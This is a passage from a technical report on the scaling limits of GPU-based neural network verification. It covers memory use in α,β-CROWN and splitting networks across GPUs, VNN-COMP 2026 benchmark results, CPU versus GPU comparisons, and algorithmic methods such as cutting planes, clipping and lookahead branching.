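Doubling the width quadruples the memory for the weights and the hidden ranges but only doubles it for the output. Doubling the depth doubles the memory for the weights and the output slopes and roughly quadruples it for the hidden slopes. Actual memory use is higher than the table shows because α-CROWN must keep data from every layer until it has computed the gradients.

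Verifiers can avoid the memory use in the last two rows during branch and bound by computing the hidden ranges once and reusing them. They can also save memory by sharing slopes. The *Bound Options* documentation for auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, describes a setting that gives all the neurons in a layer the same set of slopes when the verifier tunes their ranges. In the example, this cuts the hidden slopes from 180 MB to 180 KB per subproblem but makes the bounds slightly looser.

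Convolutional networks have few weights for their number of neurons, because each filter applies the same weights at every position in the image. The first two layers of VGG-16 have about 3.2 million neurons each, but the filters between them contain only 36,864 weights, or about 150 KB. A full matrix of coefficients between the two layers would take 41 TB. Each neuron receives input from just 576 others, so almost all the entries are zero, and storing just the nonzero ones would take 7.4 GB.

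GPUPoly packs its coefficients this way, although its protection against rounding error then doubles the memory they need. If the packed matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes the rows in chunks. The existing GPU version of full CROWN did not do this and ran out of memory on most of the networks Müller and colleagues tested, so they compared GPUPoly with the less precise CROWN-IBP.

### Splitting one network across two GPUs

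Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the memory limit with two methods from large-model training. They ran both on pairs of 48 GB Nvidia A40 GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across GPUs. With two GPUs, each computes half of a layer's neurons. In the next layer, each GPU multiplies its half by the matching weights, and the GPUs add their partial sums. Each GPU therefore holds half of the weights and half of the coefficients.

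The test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and its weights took about 4 GB. With a batch of 2,048 inputs, CROWN's peak memory was 26.8 GB on one GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two. Most of this memory held data for the batch. Storing one number per hidden neuron for every input in the batch takes 2.1 GB, and the single-GPU peak was enough to hold the weights and about ten such arrays.

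But this method loosened the bounds by up to 792 on the six-layer MNIST network because it replaced some of CROWN's hidden ranges with intervals. Computing those ranges with CROWN would require the GPUs to exchange data throughout another backward pass. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think this extra communication could recover most of the lost precision, but they did not build that version because their other method already gave exact results.

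That method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that both have the complete matrix, and afterwards each discards the half it received. Each GPU still does all the arithmetic a single GPU would, and the bounds were identical to the last bit in all eight tests. Each GPU also still has to store all the coefficients.

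Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured peak memory for CROWN on wide dense networks:

| Network | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two GPUs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 39% |

Splitting the weights can explain only a small part of these savings. The eight-layer network has at most about 540 MB of weights, so halving them would save no more than 270 MB, but peak memory use fell by almost 6,500 MB. For the four-layer networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's memory model predicts savings of only 12% to 21%. They attribute the difference to extra buffers and fragmented memory in the single-GPU runs. A single-GPU program that used memory more efficiently might therefore achieve much of the saving.

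Their model also predicts diminishing returns from adding GPUs. If a four-layer network needs two coefficient matrices in memory at once, peak memory is 6 units on one GPU and 5 units on each of two GPUs, where a unit is the size of one layer's weight matrix. Adding more GPUs can never reduce the peak below 3 units per GPU, because each GPU still needs both coefficient matrices and one complete weight matrix.

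### Slopes dominate during branch and bound

Splitting the weights across GPUs saved little or no memory once the verifier began branching. On a medium-sized CIFAR-100 residual network, it lowered peak memory on each GPU from 960 MB to 930 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran ten rounds of branch and bound on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons. With batches of 512 subproblems, peak memory was 212 MB on one GPU and 216 MB on each of two. With batches of 4,096, it was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. The additional 4 MB came from exchanging the weights.

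They conclude that the slopes are the bottleneck, taking about 1.5 GB compared with 1.5 MB for the weights. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* lists 532,000 parameters for this network, which would take 2.1 MB, but this doesn't change the conclusion. However, the 1.5 GB matches the total peak memory at the larger batch size, so it probably includes more than the slopes.

Memory use at the two batch sizes implies a fixed overhead of about 22 MB plus 0.37 MB per subproblem. If each subproblem has nine output properties, its slopes take 6 × 9 × 256 × 4 bytes, or about 55 KB. The library's default optimiser, Adam, also keeps a gradient and two running averages for every slope, which raises the total to about 220 KB. The remaining 150 KB probably holds coefficients and other intermediate results. The slopes and the data for tuning them therefore plausibly account for most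 of the memory, but the experiment did not measure them separately.

At 0.37 MB each, about 130,000 subproblems would fit on a 48 GB GPU. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat lower figure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, saying that a GPU can process "tens of thousands" at once. Fewer would fit for a larger network.

Slopes can also fill memory before any branching. α-CROWN proved a property of a large CIFAR-100 residual network without branching, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that the slopes took more than 4 GB, compared with about 95 MB for the weights. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory use by about 30 MB. On a small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights, peak memory use was 1,020 MB.

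These comparisons are fair because Vorobyov and Ilyushin corrected the error that had produced their spurious 27-fold advantage. They added a setting that fixes the batch size and turns off early stopping and pruning, so that one GPU and two GPUs do the same work. With this setting and the larger batch size, both setups bounded 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds on the MNIST network. But the setting disables features that a single GPU would normally use, so the results do not show which setup is better in practice. The study's tables give no running times.

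### What more memory buys

When memory use grows with the square of layer width, m times the memory allows layers √m times as wide. An 80 GB GPU has five times the memory of a 16 GB one, so it allows layers about 2.2 times as wide. The 34% saving from splitting the weights allows layers about 23% wider. If depth grows in proportion to width, the memory needed for the hidden ranges' slopes grows with the fourth power of width, and five times the memory allows a network only about 1.5 times as wide and deep.

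Doubling a network's width makes a full CROWN pass take up to eight times as long, but the pass still finishes. Doubling the width also quadruples the memory needed for the weights and hidden ranges. If the GPU doesn't have that much, the same program cannot run, and waiting longer doesn't help.

The verifier can often avoid running out of memory by using less at once. The simplest way is to shrink the batch, as David Shriver did for large networks with Agate, one of the 2026 competition's tools. If the memory for each subproblem grows with the square of the network's width, doubling the width cuts the largest possible batch to about a quarter. A smaller batch barely slows the search if it still keeps the GPU busy, but otherwise arithmetic units sit idle and the search takes longer.

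The small, fast memory that each group of GPU threads shares imposes a similar limit. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) describes a verifier that gives each subproblem its own thread. Its linear bounds need memory in proportion to the number of inputs, so fewer threads fit in each group when a network has many inputs or wide hidden layers.

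GPU memory stops the verifier only when a single subproblem doesn't fit, even when processed in chunks. Verifying the network in parts is one way around this limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, a framework that replaces one large verification problem with a sequence of smaller ones. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier proves a condition about the output of one part, then assumes it when analysing the next. Finding conditions that are loose enough to prove but tight enough to be useful is difficult, so CoVeNN refines them repeatedly.

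### Spreading subproblems over many GPUs

Since the batch takes up most of the memory, the natural way to use more GPUs is to divide the subproblems among them. Each GPU needs its own copy of the weights but stores slopes only for its share of the subproblems. Four GPUs could hold four times as many subproblems and, at best, bound them four times as fast. By the earlier formula, a fourfold speedup allows two more levels of splitting, or 40 more unstable neurons if c is 0.05.

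CPU verifiers already divide a problem into pieces for separate workers. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* describes Split-and-Conquer, an algorithm in the verifier Marabou that splits either the input region or the neurons' states. The evaluation included a preliminary run on a large cloud platform.

The main difficulty is that some subproblems take much longer than others. In the earlier two-neuron example, the verifier proved one half immediately but had to split the other half again. A worker that received only the easy half would soon be idle. Workers can hand subproblems to each other, but the coordination takes time. VeriStable, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, instead gives its workers independent subproblems of roughly equal difficulty. It waits for all of them to finish, then pools the impossible combinations of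 neuron states they found.

There is little evidence so far on how well this works with several GPUs. A better algorithm can also leave fewer subproblems to divide. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a branch-and-bound verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. On one group of problems, the verifier was 5.5 times as fast as an earlier tool, mostly because one proof could settle many subproblems that the earlier tool had to bound separately. That gain would remain on a single GPU.

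Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave dividing the slopes and subproblems across GPUs to future work. They used at most two GPUs and ran branch and bound on only three of their networks. Dividing the subproblems wouldn't help if the network were so large that a single subproblem exceeded one GPU's memory. Of their two methods, tensor parallelism is better suited to such a network because only it splits the coefficients as well as the weights. However, it made the bounds on deep networks too loose to be useful.

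## What size of network is verified today, and how does difficulty grow with width?

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with other complete verifiers on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, which classify 32-by-32 images and have at most 6,756 ReLU neurons. Five years later, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties of VGG-16, which classifies 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs and has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, 2,000 times as many. But verifiers still can't decide some properties of much smaller networks. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided on two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

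### The largest network was not the hardest

The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks from the 2026 competition. The time limit for VGG-16 is an average over its properties.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
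| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The share solved falls as the networks get smaller. VGG-16 had a longer time limit, and some of its properties are very mild because they let only one pixel change. Each neuron in its first layer takes input from a 3-by-3 window, so one pixel can affect nine positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area widens with depth, but tracing it through every layer gives at most about 420,000 neurons, or 3% of the network. The other 97% receive the same input for every picture in the region, so they are stable however large the network is.

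Other VGG-16 properties allow all 150,528 input values to change, and α,β-CROWN proved those too. Most neurons can remain stable even when every pixel changes, if the perturbation radius is small enough.

The success rates also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could already prove. For the transformers, they removed those images and any on which an attack found a counterexample. The 61.5% solved on the transformers is therefore a share of the harder cases, and α,β-CROWN's success rate on all images would probably be higher. The description of the VGG-16 benchmark includes no such filter.

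The transformers' operations also make them hard to verify. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using weights that it computes from the image. To do this, it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input and applies softmax, which uses exponentials and division. Unlike splitting a ReLU, splitting the range of a product or an exponential only reduces the approximation error, so the verifier may have to split the same operation many times. The transformer properties use a radius of only 1/255, and the benchmark uses shallower and narrower networks than usual to keep verification feasible.

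The tool ACT proved all 200 properties on the transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result is hard to believe, because ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100 and received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The transformer benchmark's designers also removed the images that their attack could break, so a false claim of proof there would rarely incur a penalty.

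Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty in other benchmarks too. The largest networks in TLLVerifyBench have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 32 of the benchmark's problems. By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN showed that 36 of these properties are false by finding counterexamples, but the other nine remain undecided.

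The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, the upper line must be at least 1 at zero and the lower line at most −1. The gap at zero is therefore at least 2 however narrow the input range, whereas the gap for a ReLU shrinks as the range narrows.

Researchers have also tried to certify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, nearly as many as VGG-16. The check tests whether the model's predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 2 produced no false certificates in 450 sampled tests on GPT-2 and the smaller model BERT-tiny. However, the headline share certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54%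 with a factor of 1.5 to 40% with a factor of 2. The choice of factor is supported by random sampling, not a theorem, so the check is not a sound proof, unlike the VGG-16 results.

### A CPU and a GPU for the same rent

The newer of the competition's two GPU machines has an Nvidia A10G, 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of main memory. The CPU machine rents for the same price and has twice as many virtual processors and twice the main memory.

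The A10G's peak arithmetic rate is about six times that of the whole CPU machine at its base clock speed. In the β-CROWN experiment, the ratio was about 20. In the earlier model with c = 0.05, a sixfold speed-up allows about 52 more unstable neurons.

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, was the only complete verifier to run on the CPU machine. It computes the set of values that can reach each layer and uses an LP solver to work with that set. The table compares the number of properties it proved with α,β-CROWN's count.

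| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved by nnenum, CPU machine | Proved by α,β-CROWN, GPU machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 45 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 139 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 79 | 121 |
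| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 50 | 93 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 262 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 3 | 50 |

If we count its counterexamples, nnenum solved every Collins and LinearizeNN problem and 98.4% of ACAS Xu. The Collins networks have hundreds of inputs, but their robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 inputs to vary. All three benchmarks therefore consist largely of problems with few varying inputs, and a CPU is often enough for these.

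On the CORA benchmark, the share of problems solved overstates the advantage of using a GPU. α,β-CROWN, which ran on a GPU, solved 84% and nnenum solved 12%, but nearly all of the difference comes from counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and nnenum found one, while α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties and nnenum proved 21. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found 126 counterexamples on the same type of CPU machine as nnenum by running a standard attack first, so nnenum's low score is due far more to its weak attack than to its lack of a GPU.

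α,β-CROWN's lead is not limited to large networks, either. The safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, yet nnenum proved only 262 of the 418 properties that α,β-CROWN did, and it received 54 penalties. Differences like these probably have more to do with the algorithms than with the chips.

nnenum did not enter the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, the tools with the most proofs all ran on the GPU machine, but their results varied widely. α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, Vibecheck 125, NeuralSAT 104, Bright 89 and PyRAT 88, while n2v proved none. The spread among tools on identical hardware shows that having a GPU is not sufficient.

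NNV's results leave it unclear whether CPU methods can compete on these networks. NNV is credited with 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, and all but one of its methods run only on the CPU. The exception uses conformal prediction, which estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs and gives a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks. The published totals do not separate its probabilistic results from proofs, so we cannot tell how many of the 93 and 80 were proved on a CPU.

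### Bounding without branching

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching if the bound is still inconclusive. On CIFAR-100 it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Branching alone may not explain this gap, because the tools also ran on different hardware, with SuperSimple on the CPU machine.

Some evidence suggests that the hardware mattered. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple could succeed only with α-CROWN's tuned slopes. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's GPU tests, α-CROWN proved one CIFAR-100 property without branching, but the slopes took up several gigabytes. Tuning that many slopes on a CPU may take longer than the 100 seconds allowed. Running SuperSimple on the GPU machine would isolate the hardware's effect, and its code supports both CPUs and GPUs.

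On easier benchmarks, branching added little. SuperSimple proved 120 of the MalBeWare properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, on networks with up to 1.5 million parameters. This shows that a CPU can bound networks of that size within the time limit, at least when the bounds need no refinement. But on ACAS Xu, whose networks are at most an eighth the size of the MalBeWare ones, SuperSimple proved only 54 of 139 properties.

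*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT in third place on the CPU machine, ahead of two tools that had chosen the GPU machine. PyRAT came third again in 2026, this time with a GPU. The benchmarks and competitors had changed, so comparing the rankings doesn't show how much the GPU helped, but the 2025 result shows that a tool could still place highly without one.

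### What happened when the networks got wider

The timeout rates given earlier for two widths of CIFAR-10 network come from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed for the 2026 competition. The full results cover three pairs of networks, each consisting of a standard seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, and a wider version. They use the same 10,000 images per network and 1,000-second limit as the earlier figures.

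| Images and radius | Network | Correctly classified | Proved | Timed out | Timeouts as a share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 5.7% |
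| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.6% |

The last column leaves out images that the network misclassifies before any change, but the pattern stays the same. Timeouts more than doubled on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, rose by about 70% on TinyImageNet, and did not rise at 8/255.

At 2/255, the wide network had 576 fewer proofs and 775 more timeouts than the standard network, but it also classified 183 more images correctly. If every correctly classified image without a proof or a timeout had a counterexample, the standard network had 1,092 counterexamples and the wide one had 1,076. The wide network was therefore harder to verify, but not necessarily less robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the images that timed out are robust.

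These measurements can't establish a growth rate, because there are only two points per curve and the benchmark's description doesn't include the ratio between the two widths. If the wide network is twice as wide, a straight line, a power law and an exponential all fit the two timeout rates at 2/255 exactly. At four times the original width, they predict timeout rates of about 30%, 31% and 68%, respectively.

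A timeout rate also depends on both the number of subproblems and the time each one takes. Doubling the number of filters in every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic for most convolutional layers. If the GPU is already fully used, the verifier can then bound only about a quarter as many subproblems in 1,000 seconds, so more runs will time out even if the search trees stay the same size. A faster GPU could undo that part of the increase, but it would help much less with any part that comes from larger trees. Separating the two effects would require the number of subproblems for each run, including how many remained open when time ran out.

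Some of the wide network's extra timeouts could also come from its training settings rather than its width, because each network was trained separately. The benchmark builds on *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which tries hundreds of training configurations per benchmark and finds that they produce different trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate but has fewer proofs, so it may be at a different point on that trade-off.

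The flat result at 8/255 might have a similar explanation. Training for a large radius may leave few unstable neurons in either network, so extra width adds little to the search. Counting the unstable neurons would test this. Measuring growth properly would require at least four or five widths, several training runs at each width, similar accuracy across the networks, and a time limit long enough that few verification runs reach it.

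### How many more problems would a tenfold speed-up solve?

With a tenfold speed-up, a verifier can also solve the problems that used to take between one and ten times the time limit. The number of such problems is hard to predict because running times can vary enormously, even among networks of the same size.

The first 45 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 results illustrate this. All 45 properties hold, and every ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. nnenum's times ranged from 0.99 to 77.5 seconds. With a one-second limit, it would have solved one problem. Raising the limit to ten seconds would have added 29, raising it to a hundred would have added the remaining 15, and raising it to a thousand would have added none. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the same problems, so the wide spread comes from nnenum's method as well as from the problems.

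The Challenging Certified Training benchmark has a more useful range of difficulty. Kaulen sampled its 60 problems according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in the 1,000-second runs:

| Earlier running time | Problems in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 12 |
| 10–100 s | 12 |
| 100–1,000 s | 18 |
| Timed out at 1,000 s | 18 |

In the competition, the time limit averaged 360 seconds and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems. A machine ten times as fast would do the equivalent of 3,600 seconds of work in that time. If the two sets of runs used comparable machines and settings, it would solve all 42 problems that had finished within 1,000 seconds, and so between 4 and 22 more than in the competition. The exact number depends on how many of the 18 problems that timed out at 1,000 seconds needed less than 3,600 seconds, which those runs cannot show.

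The CPU and GPU runs of β-CROWN offer a direct test of faster hardware. The GPU processed branches more than 50 times as fast as one CPU core on both networks, but the average times from Wang and colleagues imply that it cut the timeout rate only from 4% to 3% on Base and from 4% to 2% on Wide. The CPU had already solved 96% of the problems within an hour, which left little room to improve, but between half and three quarters of the problems that timed out on the CPU also timed out on the GPU.

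Someone who has to verify thousands of images may care more about total running time than about the last few proofs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 images timed out across the six networks. The timed-out runs took about 832 hours, or nearly five weeks on one machine, and produced no answers.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to avoid this waste by training a model to predict from features of a branch-and-bound run whether it will time out, and stopping the run early if so. This cut total running time by 64% on average while certifying about as many properties. Without early stopping, a machine would need to be about 2.8 times as fast to achieve the same reduction.

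The saving suggests that many timeouts can be recognised long before the limit, so probably not all of these runs were about to finish. But the prediction covers only whether a run will exceed the limit, not by how much. A run that needs twice the limit would finish in time with a tenfold speed-up, while one that needs a thousand times the limit would not, and the prediction doesn't distinguish them.

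### Vibecheck

The runner-up in 2026 was a new GPU verifier, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track, and α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, solved 3,164. Vibecheck received no penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. (Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and proposed the VGG-16 benchmark, on which Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties.)

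The totals make the two tools look closer than they are on difficult problems. Both solved every problem in ten of the 24 benchmarks, and those ten contain more than half of all the problems. On the remaining 1,569 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 86.7% and Vibecheck 83.1%. The gap was wider on some of the hardest benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
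| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 |

Some of these results suggest a common limit. On CORA, both tools proved 25 properties and found 127 counterexamples, leaving 28 problems undecided. NeuralSAT solved one fewer and PyRAT two fewer. Since four separately written programs solved almost the same number of problems, faster code in any one of them seems unlikely to solve many more within the time limit, which averages only 30 seconds on this benchmark. Comparing the results problem by problem would show whether all four failed on the same 28.

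But a limit shared by these tools need not apply to every verifier. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, tuned slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU, so it has most of α,β-CROWN's main ingredients. Two programs with similar methods and time limits, running on the same hardware, should fail on similar problems. Vibecheck is good evidence that an AI coding agent can help a small team reproduce most of the leading verifier's performance in two months. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the computation needed for verification must grow, because a method that produced fewer subproblems might get past the point where both tools stop.

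## Do algorithms that run well on GPUs reduce the number of subproblems?

The number of subproblems depends less on hardware than the other two terms in the cost formula do, as β-CROWN's identical branch counts on the Deep network showed. If the count falls at a given network size, the algorithm has improved, even if the test ran on a GPU.

Only finished runs allow a fair comparison of subproblem counts, because a faster chip gets through more subproblems before a timeout. A lower count saves time only if each subproblem doesn't take much longer to bound.

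A lower count also doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. The table uses the earlier model, in which U unstable neurons produce 2^(cU) subproblems, with c = 0.05. It compares a method that removes 96% of the subproblems at every size with one that lowers c to 0.04.

| Unstable neurons | Original count | 96% fewer at every size | c lowered to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,024 | 41 | 256 |
| 400 | 1.0 million | 42,000 | 66,000 |
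| 600 | 1.1 billion | 43 million | 17 million |
| 800 | 1.1 trillion | 44 billion | 4.3 billion |

A 96% cut divides the number of subproblems by 25. This offsets 4.6 levels of splitting, or about 93 more unstable neurons, whatever the network's size. Lowering c reduces the number by less than this uniform cut below about 464 unstable neurons and by increasingly more above that. At 464, both methods would show the same 96% reduction, so a result at one size can't distinguish them.

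### Cutting planes

An integer-programming solver gives each unstable ReLU a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. To get a bound quickly, the solver lets z take any value from 0 to 1. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that tightens the bound by ruling out some fractional values without ruling out any solution where every z is 0 or 1.

GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of β-CROWN, can include any such constraint in bound propagation. Each cut gets its own multiplier, much as each split does in β-CROWN, so the bounding still runs on the GPU. But the cuts came from a general integer-programming solver. Zhou, Brix and colleagues explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024) that relying on this solver limits GCP-CROWN to small networks, because on large ones it may not return any cuts before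 time runs out.

BICCOS derives its cuts from the search tree. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. The verifier can add this constraint to every other subproblem.

In this form, however, the cut can't help the search that produced it. If the verifier split on neuron 1 and then on neuron 3, every remaining subproblem has at least one of them active, so it already satisfies the cut. The same is true for any closed branch, because every other subproblem in the tree differs from it on at least one split.

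BICCOS therefore shortens its cuts. It scores each neuron's influence on the proof and drops neurons that are unnecessary for it. If making neuron 3 inactive is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also fixes neuron 3 as active in the half of the tree where neuron 1 is active. Shorter cuts also rule out more activation patterns. A cut on three neurons rules out one pattern in eight, compared with one in 1,024 for a cut on ten.

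BICCOS also grows many shallow trees before the main search. In the earlier example, f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, one tree splits on h₁ and proves the half where it is inactive. Another splits on h₂ and does the same. Together the two cuts force both neurons to be active, which raises the bound on what is left from −0.5 to 0.5 and completes the proof. (This takes six bounds and the ordinary search took five, so the example is too small to show a saving.)

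Cuts make the number of subproblems depend slightly on hardware. A sequential search can use a new cut on the next subproblem, but a GPU that bounds a thousand subproblems at once has already started on the other 999 by the time it finds a cut.

Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful cuts and proves more properties than other verifiers, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that were too large for GCP-CROWN's solver. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found smaller gains in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, which compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on fourteen networks. BICCOS verified at most 1.5 percentage points more images, and on six of the networks it verified no more. But these tests limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Both tools' bounds are loose in that setting,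 so the results may understate what the cuts can do.

### Clipping away what is already proved

CROWN's bound on f is a linear function of the input, but a basic verifier uses only its minimum. In the same example, the bound is f ≥ 0.5 − x₁. Its minimum is −0.5, which is inconclusive, but the bound is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5. This already proves f > 0 on three quarters of the box.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) discards that part. In the remaining strip, where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, both weighted sums range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line tightens to 0.8z + 0.4, and CROWN now gives f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁, which is at least 0.1, so clipping proves the property with two bounds and no splits.

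This version, called relaxed clipping, shrinks the box using a formula that takes about n operations for n inputs. The verifier has saved a linear function for every hidden neuron, so it can narrow the hidden ranges by minimising those functions over the smaller box, without new backward passes. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this reduced the time per subproblem from about 10 seconds to 0.3. Earlier GPU verifiers had skipped narrowing the hidden ranges for each subproblem because it took too long.

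Relaxed clipping suits networks with few inputs. It can narrow an input's range only if moving that input across its whole range could raise the linear function's minimum above zero. In the example, moving x₁ changes the function by 2, and the minimum is only 0.5 below zero. Each of an image's 3,072 inputs usually has a small effect, so the box shrinks only when the minimum is already just below zero and the property is nearly proved.

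Complete clipping avoids this problem by keeping the slanted edge of the region. It finds the minimum of each hidden neuron's linear function over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint, using a multiplier β as β-CROWN does for the output. With a single constraint, it needs no gradient steps because the bound is piecewise linear in β and its best value is at one of the corners, where some input's coefficient passes through zero. In the earlier β-CROWN example, the bound −|β − 1| − |β − 0.5| has corners at 0.5 and 1, and both give the exact minimum of −0.5. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

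One round of this took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even when limited to ten iterations, and was about as accurate.

Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems, but only "in some instances". The α,β-CROWN team gives a more modest example in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. Clipping reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% when the team verified Lyapunov functions, which show that a controller is stable, and halving the number of subproblems saves one level of splitting.

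### Lookahead branching

A verifier can also reduce the number of subproblems by choosing better neurons to split. α,β-CROWN's standard rule, FSB, makes a shortlist with a quick score, tries one split on each candidate, and keeps the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries two levels of splits instead, but only for the first few rounds, because a bad choice at the top of the tree affects everything below it.

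The score favours balanced splits. If a split makes *a* neurons stable in one half and *b* in the other, Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs, scores it as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each half scores 2.3. The α,β-CROWN version applies a similar formula to improvements in the bounds.

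Lookahead can show that a neuron is stable before any real split. If a neuron is active in both halves of a trial split, it must be active in the whole subproblem. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where narrower ranges can loosen CROWN's bounds.

Lookahead in α,β-CROWN considers 15 candidates and needs six bounds for each to cover two levels of splits, so one decision can take 90 extra bounds. On an A100 GPU, lookahead still reduced the average time on solved problems that needed branching by 8% to 22%, depending on the network, and the tool solved two more problems in total. The reductions were smallest on the two networks where it solved an extra problem, possibly because those problems were slow and raised the averages.

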